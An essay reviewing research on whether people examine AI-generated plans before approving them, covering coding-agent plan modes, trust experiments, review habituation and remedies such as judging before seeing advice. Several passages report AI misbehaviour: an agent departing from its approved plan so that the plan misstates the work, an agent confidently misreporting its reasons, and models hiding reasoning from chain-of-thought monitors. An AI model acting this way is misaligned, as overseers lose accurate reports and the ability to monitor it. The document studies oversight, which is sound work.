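A test could use the parcel depot. Every dispatcher would see the recommended route first and could open the city's closure map, the settings panel and a tool for trying other routes. One group would see only the route. A second would also see reasons that left out the age of the closure data, and a third would see the same reasons with the age included. A fourth would see the route with an equally long list of irrelevant details, to check whether extra text of any kind makes a plan look well examined.

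About one route in ten would be flawed, compared with a third of the suggestions in the convoy experiments, because people would learn to distrust the software if flaws were much more common. Some flaws should be detectable from the visible reasons, and others only from information that the dispatcher has to open. Showing partial reasons should make dispatchers miss more flaws mainly of the second kind. If the group with partial reasons missed more flaws of both kinds, a general rise in trust would be a better explanation than early commitment.

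As in the simpler tests suggested earlier for each link, the software would log what dispatchers opened, and the experimenter would sometimes ask them what they thought the software had checked. On a random selection of flawed routes, the software would automatically open the closure map beside the plan. If the partial-reasons group then caught as many flaws as the plan-only group, its lower catch rate on the other routes would come from ending the search early. If it still caught fewer, slanted evaluation would be the more likely cause.

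The hypothesis would fail if dispatchers shown partial reasons opened as much information and caught as many hidden flaws as those shown only the route. If each person judged one flawed route, the experiment would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35%. If each person judged 60 routes, six of them flawed, and their answers on the flawed routes had a correlation of 0.3, about 71 people per group would be enough, compared with the 20 in the convoy experiments.

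## Do people examine the plans that AI agents propose?

The planners in the flight and convoy experiments could only propose routes. An AI agent built on a large language model (software trained to predict and write text) can plan almost any task described in words, and it writes the plan in words too. Software developers see these plans in the "plan mode" of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

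*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how a plan mode works. When a developer asks for a change to a program, the agent reads the related files, looks for other code that depends on them, and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then writes a plan listing which files to change and how. The developer can approve the plan, ask for a revision or, in some tools, edit the text directly. The agent starts changing the code only after the developer approves the plan.

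The agent then uses the approved plan as its instructions, so a flaw in the plan can pass directly into the code. Liu and colleagues, cited by Felder and colleagues, studied 16,991 runs of coding agents and found that suitable plans helped agents fix more problems, while agents with poor plans did worse than agents with no plan. The agents also often departed from their plans.

A developer who approves a plan after a glance may have committed to it too early, but may also be rushed, tired or sensibly relying on later checks. These causes can look the same from outside, but what should make the developer examine the plan for longer depends on the cause.

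| Why the developer approves quickly | What should lead to a longer look |
|---|---|
| Early commitment: the plan already seems right | Sketching a solution before reading the plan |
| Haste: other work is waiting | More time |
| Fatigue or habit: this is the fortieth approval today | A break, or fewer approvals |
| Reliance on a later check: the developer will read the code anyway | Learning that nobody will check the code |

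Researchers have mostly recorded approvals, ratings and what people said about them, without varying these conditions. They can therefore usually only infer why someone approved a plan quickly.

### Trust in flawed everyday plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell an agent's good plans from its bad ones. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248, excluding those who failed attention checks or produced many poor plans. Participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were sound and three were flawed.

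The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it as it was. Within each half, some participants could check and correct every action as the agent carried out the plan, while the others only received the result. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

The table covers the two groups that could not edit the plan. The last column gives the results when participants could not correct the agent's actions either.

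| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Automatic runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans and the same share trusted the sound ones, so their answers revealed almost nothing about which plans were flawed.

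The currency task is the clearest failure. It called for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out a transaction every time. The tutorial had explained this limit, so participants had enough information to spot the problem.

Trust in the other flawed plans is less clearly a mistake. The researchers gave the credit card plan 3 out of 5 for quality, but the agent got the right result in 78% of automatic runs, so someone who expected a correct outcome was usually right. The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was sound, and He and colleagues counted trust in it as well placed, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

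Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35 out of 5, but it made the repair plan and all three sound plans worse. The alarm plan, for example, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other.

Of the 121 of these participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they seem to have had trouble telling which parts needed changing. They deleted steps 394 times but split a step in two, the repair the currency plan needed, only 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, and they may have deleted details that the agent needed.

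Being able to correct the agent later explains little of participants' trust in flawed plans, since those who could do so trusted 89% of them and those who couldn't trusted 86%. Haste is a more plausible explanation, because the money and the trips weren't real and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only five pence. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which could be early commitment or a way to save effort.

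The later check was also a weak safeguard. In the trip task, letting people who could not edit the plan check each action raised their share of correct results from 6% to 23%. It made no difference in the currency task, because nobody could add the missing step once the agent had started.

The experiment did not isolate anchoring, since no group planned a task without first seeing the agent's plan. Felder and colleagues cite it as evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, but showing an increase would require a comparison with people who saw no plan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than the ones developers use in 2026. Newer agents probably make fewer elementary mistakes like the one in the currency plan, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, so the rate of misplaced trust could now be higher or lower.

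### Approving a plan to see what the code looks like

Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, studied how engineers approve plans in real work. The software company Atlassian gave its engineers an agent called HULA. It takes a task from Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and proposes which files to change and how. The engineer can add instructions, edit the plan or ask for a new one. After the engineer approves the plan, HULA writes the code, which the engineer can then turn into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the program.

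Over two months in 2024, engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks. It produced plans for 527 of them, and engineers approved 433, or 82%. HULA then wrote code for 376 tasks, but engineers opened pull requests for only 95 and merged 56.

Engineers could improve a plan before approving it, so the 82% doesn't measure how many plans they accepted as written. The researchers counted anyone who didn't go on to the next step as having dropped out, whether they disliked the plan or stopped for an unrelated reason, so engineers didn't necessarily reject the other 18%.

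Many of the plans appear to have been weak. In a separate test on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, HULA working without human help identified on average only 30% of the files that engineers had changed. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have approached the task. The survey figures are percentages of users, while the 82% is a percentage of plans, so the gap doesn't show that engineers approved plans they disagreed with.

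Engineers were much more selective about the code than about the plans. Approving a plan quickly could be a low-risk way to test it, since they could look at the code the agent wrote and throw it away. The low number of pull requests suggests that many engineers did check the code at that later stage. However, 14 survey respondents said it was difficult to go back and change earlier stages, so an engineer who approved a plan intending to fix it after seeing the code may have found this harder than expected.

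Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, the company's own account, reports about 900 merged pull requests. That suggests engineers found HULA useful, but it doesn't show how closely they read the plans. To detect early commitment, researchers would need to know which files engineers opened before approving a plan, and whether those engineers caught fewer planning mistakes than engineers who had first listed the files themselves.

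### What developers say they do

Before building a new planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, nine of them from large companies. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or passed straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

Their reasons varied. Some expected to inspect the code or could undo the change. One spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, choosing to check the code more closely than the plan. Another said the agent's repeated requests for confirmation had got them into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A third read at most one page of any plan, and reported that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

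By the break-even test for checking, spending 3 minutes reading that section would have been worthwhile only if the chance of finding such a problem there was above one in ten. We can't tell from one bad outcome whether the chance was that high.

In the interviews, practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work. This is the interview finding closest to the early commitment hypothesis. A plan that accurately restates the request easily passes the check for understanding, and if that makes the whole plan seem sound, people will stop looking for problems too soon. But proposals were especially difficult to check in unfamiliar code, so some people may have checked only the agent's understanding because they couldn't judge the proposal.

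Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. Many developers worked hard on plans. They broke tasks into small pieces, questioned the agent's choices, and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. One would ask the agent, "why do you think we need two classes?" The hypothesis does not apply to a developer who starts with a preferred solution, because the agent's plan is not the first one they consider.

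The same developers rarely watched the agent work. When they reviewed its output, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan," and added that what happened in between didn't matter. Another had tried to follow every step but found that this didn't scale. Some read all the code, especially when it had to fit into a larger system.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can inspect, not as laziness. This fairly describes the developers' motives, but the shortcuts can still let errors through.

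In the two sets of interviews, some people skim the plan because they will read the code, and others skim the code because they have read the plan. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Either habit can be reasonable if the other check is thorough. But both checks may be light if one person has both habits, or if one colleague approves the plan, another reviews the code, and each relies on the other's check.

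Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are flawed, and that a developer catches half of the flaws by reading the plan carefully, catches 80% of any that remain by reading the code carefully, and catches none by skimming. If the developer reads both carefully, one flaw gets through. If the developer skims the plan but reads the code carefully, two get through. If the developer skims both, all ten get through.

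Interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the samples are small and people don't always know why they stopped reading. Someone persuaded by a plan would probably say that it looked fine, and might honestly add that they were busy.

### Does approval become a habit?

If practitioners learn to approve plans without examining them, their behavior should change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI coding agents, written by 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten. The reviewers judged finished code, not plans, so the results apply to plan approval only by analogy.

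Reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The pull requests did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

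Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why reviewers became more approving: they had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much work, or approving had become a reflex. They favor a combination of reflex and growing workload, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers who had sensibly come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

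That argument is weak, because the number of comments doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the code. A reviewer who reads every line of good code may have nothing to say about it. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. The agents received updates during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a longer queue but doesn't show how long they spent reading.

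Even if the reflex is real, it differs from early commitment. A reflex develops over many approvals and should be weakest on the first, whereas early commitment is one plan's effect on its reader and should appear even the first time someone uses an agent. Most participants in the plan-then-execute experiment trusted the flawed plans despite having no long history with that agent. Habit therefore explains their behavior poorly, though some may have brought the habit from other software.

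### When developers review more and become more willing to proceed

Felder and colleagues used their interviews to design Waypoint, a planning tool that replaces the usual block of text with a structured document. The document lists the plan's assumptions and labels each one by what supports it: evidence in the code, an outside source, a test the agent will run later, or only the agent's assertion. It also shows which sources the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach, the alternatives it rejected, and the tests the finished work must pass. Developers can comment on any part, reject an assumption, or edit the text.

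In the experiment, 16 developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code none of them knew. They planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the features. Developers worked on each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out reliably on its own, and then accepted it.

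| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Rounds of revision, all developers | 21 | 21 |
| Questions, requests and other interventions | 54 | 83 |
| Interventions about behavior, implementation or tests | 20 | 41 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The interventions differed in kind as well as number. Requests for tests or evidence rose from 6 in the ordinary mode to 20 with Waypoint, and corrections to what the software should do rose from 7 to 15. Requests to change how the plan was presented fell from 12 to 7. However, eight of the Waypoint interventions only endorsed something in the plan, which nobody did in the ordinary mode.

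The times don't establish that developers commit too early in an ordinary plan mode or that Waypoint prevents it, because they include the minutes that the agent spent rewriting the plan. Developers may also have had just as many objections in the ordinary mode but kept some to themselves because raising them took more effort, in which case a shortage of comments wouldn't show that they had already made up their minds. One developer using Waypoint liked not having to copy part of the plan into the chat to comment on it.

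Developers made no interventions in 7 of the 32 planning sessions. Reliance on later checks is a less likely explanation in this experiment, because the developers neither wrote the code nor inspected it afterwards and so had no later chance to correct the plan. Some may still have skimmed out of habit from their usual work, where there is a later check. Others may have read the plan carefully and found nothing to change.

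The difference in willingness to let the agent proceed was statistically significant (p = 0.035). But after using Waypoint, developers did not score significantly better on a short quiz or rate their understanding of the plan significantly higher on the questionnaire. When the researchers asked them at the end to choose between the tools, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them the better understanding.

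**The developers may have had good reason to be more willing.** They had made more corrections, and most of those ended up in the plan. A person can reasonably trust a plan more after fixing it, even without learning more about the rest of the program. The quiz was a poor test of what developers learned by fixing the plan, because two of its three questions were about the program's structure and how it worked, and developers had to answer from memory.

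The agents' later work also supports this view. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further human help, then checked whether the code reflected the developers' requests. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. They also added an average of 7.6 test cases with Waypoint, compared with 3.3 with the ordinary plans. But the two sets of requests were different, and Waypoint also prompted the agent to check its work against the plan, so the developers' review can't account for all of the improvement.

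**The format may also have made the plan look more thoroughly checked than it was.** Labels, evidence and lists of tests suggest diligence, but the agent itself wrote them. If it cited a file that didn't support an assumption, the citation might reassure a developer who didn't open the file. Something similar may have happened in the first convoy experiment, where adding the time of each report raised trust but lowered the catch rate. Spending 18 minutes on a plan could also make a developer feel they had done enough.

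The results don't show which of these explanations is right. The quiz had three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference in understanding. More importantly, the researchers did not plant any flaws in the plans, so they could not measure how often people would catch one. The code from all 32 plans passed every test of the required behavior, and so did the code from 16 extra runs in which the agents had no plan at all. By that standard, letting the agent proceed was a good decision with either tool, even for a developer who hadn't read the plan.

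The tests missed some problems. One agent using an ordinary plan passed them all despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. An experiment could add a convincingly labeled false assumption to some plans to test whether Waypoint helps developers find it or makes them more likely to accept it.

### What a written plan leaves out

A developer can read a whole plan and still miss a fact that makes it unworkable, because the plan may not show every constraint it has to meet. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

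Waypoint tries to recover premises that the agent used but didn't state by having it reread its draft and list them. This can't reveal a restriction that the agent never found. In that case, the plan can at most list where the agent looked, so that a developer who knows about the wiki can notice that it is missing. The list wouldn't help a new employee who has never heard of the wiki. If that employee approved the plan, the cause would be a lack of knowledge rather than early commitment, however long they spent reading it.

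A plan also doesn't show what the agent will do after approval. In the Waypoint experiment, one developer using an ordinary plan mode asked the agent not to change 83 places in the code one by one. The accepted plan included a shared component to avoid this. The agent built the component but used it in only one place, then made separate changes across 34 files. Even after reading the plan carefully, a developer who took it as a record of the work would have believed that the agent had followed the request.

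Developers can sometimes fill gaps in a plan by reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This reasoning may mention an alternative that the plan leaves out or a doubt about an assumption, but it is becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

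One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing down their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

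The trend may continue as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

None of these tests involved a person reviewing a plan, so their relevance to early commitment is an inference. If a model can, without writing anything down, do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes, it could presumably also compare two designs and write down only the one it chose. The developer would then find no trace of the rejected design in either the plan or the reasoning. This would change little for many developers at first, because those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely read the reasoning.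 It would matter more to careful developers who do read it, because they might take the lack of recorded doubts as a sign that there was no reason to doubt the plan.

Such a developer can still ask the agent why it chose a design, but the answer may be unreliable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time and sounded very confident even then.

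## What helps a supervisor keep looking?

The most direct remedy is to have supervisors reach their own answer before they see the plan, so that the plan can't be their starting point. Other remedies show the plan first but try to keep supervisors searching longer or make their evaluation fairer. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on diagnoses and other single judgements, so any benefit for plans with many steps is inferred.

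### Judging before seeing the advice

Early experiments with members of the public gave mixed results. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people predicted slightly better when they recorded their own prediction before seeing the software's, but a similar experiment in 2021 found no difference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) instead tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and marked any at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise them.

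When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Comparing findings rated just below 60% with those rated just above it is a sharper test, because the two sets of findings are much alike except for the triangle. At 60%, the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output from the start and by 11 points among those who answered first. Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers afterwards, so the triangles can't explain much of the 11-point jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect.

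The effect was mostly on minor findings. The reporting rates were 76% and 65% for flagged findings that needed no urgent care, and 67% and 65% for critical ones. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings, but they made this comparison only after seeing the main results. The students who chose between unmanned vehicles did not open the fuller explanation more often when the stakes were higher, so people can't be relied on to make more effort in critical cases.

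Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output were 90% accurate overall, little different from the 91% for those who saw it from the start. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because only about 7% of the findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Accuracy on the findings where radiologists usually agree is more informative. Judging first lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong.

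The study was too small to establish differences of this size. If they are real, judging first gains four correct answers per 100 when the AI is wrong and loses two per 100 when it is right, so it would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time. At that rate, judging first would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did about eight times as much harm as ignoring good advice. At the parcel depot, a flawed route that wastes 60 minutes does three times as much harm as 20 minutes of needless replanning. With medical samples on board and 300 minutes at stake, it does 15 times as much.

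Judging first did not take the radiologists longer. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, probably in part because all the radiologists had to study the X-ray anyway. But a dispatcher who had to order 31 stops by hand would do most of the work the software is meant to save. It might be enough to ask the dispatcher which canal crossing the van should use today before showing the route, but the experiment did not test partial answers like this.

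Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had already tested some lighter versions, called "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think at the moment of decision. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other people either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

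| People who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. They did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals, so people probably also rejected some good advice. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

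The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. If a 30-second wait works as well as a full answer, it would take supervisors much less effort when plans are long.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, however, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Both groups improved about equally at the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove.

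More recently, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order of judgement with a language model that explains its reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 to work through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first. In both groups, the software could then compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis.

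Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The doctors who answered first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, so both arrangements helped. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9% better, which was statistically significant. They also averaged 631 seconds per case against 688, though that difference could be due to chance.

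These results don't show that it is safe to see advice first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who relied on it were usually right to, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to measure how many the doctors would catch. Judging first appears to make people follow both good and bad advice less, so it suits a planner that is often wrong, or whose rare mistakes are very serious, better than one that is reliable and easy to correct.

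### When people hold on to their own answer

A supervisor who judges first may anchor on their own answer instead. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Those 70 were 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Some of this reluctance was reasonable, because only 52% of the AI's flags matched the reference answers. But only 39% of the radiologists' own positive findings did, so they had good reason to take the AI more seriously.

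Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's output said the AI had helped with 17% of them, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw its output from the start. Those who judged first wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time when they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, compared with 22% in the other group. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the difference is real, judging first can reduce the AI's influence but still end a search early, because people who have already answered treat a disagreement with the AI as less of a reason to look further.

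The doctors in the later trial were more willing to revise. Fourteen of those who answered first had no further exchange with the AI after it gave its analysis, yet all 14 changed something in their answers. Across all the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The way the software presented disagreement may explain the difference. The doctors got a written critique and had to either revise or keep each response. The radiologists saw triangles beside 33 answers they had already finished, and had to reopen the task to act on them. If a planner shows its route after the supervisor has sketched one, it should therefore probably point out where the two differ and why. But willingness to revise isn't always good. In the Weasel experiment, some military planners made a sound list by hand and then apparently followed the software in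 leaving something out.

**Software can also anchor on the person's answer.** Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which an AI had received the doctor's answers with 29 in which it had not. The AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the answers, despite instructions to disregard them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

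If a developer describes a preferred design and then asks a coding agent for a plan, the agent may return the same design with better arguments for it. A route optimiser that never receives the dispatcher's sketch doesn't have this problem. It is safer for the agent to write its plan without seeing the developer's, and for the developer to write their own before reading the agent's. The trial did not test this arrangement, but it follows from the results.

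### More time

Giving people more time could extend their search and let them weigh what they find more carefully. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring on AI advice as a distorted form of Bayes' rule. For a question with two possible answers, 1 and 0, their formula is:

P(Y = 1 | D, f(M)) / P(Y = 0 | D, f(M)) = [P(D | Y = 1) / P(D | Y = 0)]^α × [P(f(M) | Y = 1) / P(f(M) | Y = 0)]^β × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]^γ

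Y is the answer, D is the information the person has about the case, and f(M) is the output of the AI model M. The left side is the person's odds in favour of answer 1 after considering everything, and they choose that answer if the odds are above 1. On the right, the ratio with D measures how strongly the information favours answer 1, and the ratio with f(M) does the same for the AI's output. The last ratio is the person's odds before seeing either. The exponents α, β and γ are the weights the person gives to the information, the AI's output and their earlier belief. If all three are 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1.

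In this invented example, answer 1 means the canal bridge is open. The dispatcher starts with odds of only 2 to 1 that the bridge is open, because there have been several closures this month. The software is three times as likely to recommend the bridge when it is open as when it is closed. The city's map shows a closure, and it is ten times as likely to show one when the bridge is closed as when it is open, so the ratio for the map is 0.1.

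| How the dispatcher weighs the evidence | Calculation | Odds that the bridge is open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights are 1 | 0.1 × 3 × 2 | 0.6 (38% chance) | Avoid the bridge |
| Too much weight on the software (β = 2) | 0.1 × 3² × 2 | 1.8 (64% chance) | Use the bridge |
| Too little weight on the map (α = 0.5) | 0.1^0.5 × 3 × 2 | 1.9 (65% chance) | Use the bridge |

A dispatcher who trusts the software too much will send the van over the bridge, and so will one who trusts the map too little. Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI, and that measure can't distinguish between these two errors.

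In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether a student would pass a class, based on ten facts about the student and an AI's prediction. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, and they sometimes changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. They rejected the changed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI.

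This shows that time helped people catch errors, but not that it reduced anchoring. Someone with only 10 seconds might not finish reading the ten facts, and so might sensibly follow the AI. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's prediction, so the results can't show how much extra time would have improved their judgement without it. The river experiment, which did compare high and low anchors, found no significant effect of a time limit.

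Extra time for every decision adds up, so a second experiment with 479 people tested whether it could be reserved for the decisions that needed it most. The AI lacked three of the ten facts, so people had information it didn't. Some people got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Others got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The remaining groups had a constant time, a random mix of times, or no AI.

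Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group. But when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people with the extra time and the confidence label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36–38% in the other groups that had the AI. Extra time without the label made almost no difference. Nobody got the label without the extra time, so the label may have produced the whole improvement. Even with both, people did much worse than those without the AI, who were right 61.8% of the time.

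This approach also requires software that can detect when it might be wrong. The routing software in the van example could report full confidence in a route based on day-old closures, just as the flight planner treated its forecast as certain. A depot could instead allow more time when the data is old or the cargo is valuable, since neither condition depends on the software's confidence in its route.

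### Showing the best plan of each kind

Layton and colleagues proposed that a flight planner should show the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, and let the pilot choose. A pilot may take a single suggestion as the answer, but would have to look at the weather to choose between two, and might ask which route would be safer if the forecast was wrong. A pilot who began to doubt one route would also have another ready. The researchers presented this as speculation and did not test it.

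Some indirect support comes from research on consumer choice, where an early leader lost its advantage when people saw everything about one brand and then everything about the other. However, those people were choosing without a recommendation. If a planner marks one route as the best, the supervisor may not seriously consider the others.

Suppose the dispatcher sees the canal route, which finishes at 14:10, beside a ring-road route that finishes at 14:22. The comparison shows that the canal route saves 12 minutes but depends on one bridge. If a closed bridge would add 60 minutes, the canal route is faster on average only if the chance of a closure is below 20%. The dispatcher could check whether the bridge is open, or take the ring road and not need to know.

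But showing more plans can narrow a search. Layton and colleagues warned that people might fixate on the alternatives offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of those offered was poor. This may be what happened to the planners who repeated Weasel's omission. The alternatives may also share a flaw. If both routes use the same day-old data and the ring road is closed too, the dispatcher appears to have a real choice, but both options are bad.

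Each additional plan also gives supervisors more to read. Two routes fit easily on a map, but two designs for a program change could take many pages, and developers already skim one. A short summary of how the designs differ might work better than two complete plans. Supervisors also need to be able to create their own alternatives. Layton and colleagues recommended this because pilots weigh risk, time and fuel differently.

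### Having the software criticise the person's plan

A critiquing system points out possible problems in a person's own solution. Supervisors make their plan without first seeing one from the software, so they can't be anchored by it, and the critique gives them another chance to catch flaws in their own plan. The software may not need to be good at planning. For example, a program that can't arrange 31 stops well could still warn that a route uses a closed bridge.

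*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested a critiquing system with medical technologists, who had to identify the antibodies in blood samples. Those who used the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases than those who worked without decision support (p < 0.000005). This is good evidence that criticism is better than no help, but it doesn't show that criticism is better than a recommendation, because the comparison group had neither.

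The trial with GPT-4 provides more recent but less direct evidence. An earlier trial with the same medical cases had found no significant benefit from giving doctors an ordinary version of the model. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to tailoring the model for collaboration, which included having it critique the doctor's diagnoses. However, only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Every doctor in the new trial also had access to the critique, so its effect can't be separated from that of the AI's own diagnoses.

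Mistaken criticism can waste the supervisor's time. After a mistaken flag, one radiologist complained of spending "time searching for something that [they] ultimately decided isn't there". A lack of criticism can also mislead. If the dispatcher draws a route over the canal and the software checks it against yesterday's closures, no warning will appear, and the dispatcher may take that as approval. The software should therefore list what it checked and how old the data was. The largest drawback is that the person has to make the plan, which suits a doctor or an engineer designing a new system better than a dispatcher with twenty vans to send out.

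### Asking why the plan could be wrong

A supervisor can also see the plan first and then look for reasons to reject it. This could weaken the impression that someone has already examined the plan thoroughly, and counteract the tendency to weigh evidence in its favour. Warning people about anchoring usually does little to protect them, so supervisors need a more specific instruction.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested whether "considering the opposite" reduces anchoring. They reasoned that if an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, listing arguments against it should bring contrary facts to mind. Experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by an anchor when they listed such arguments.

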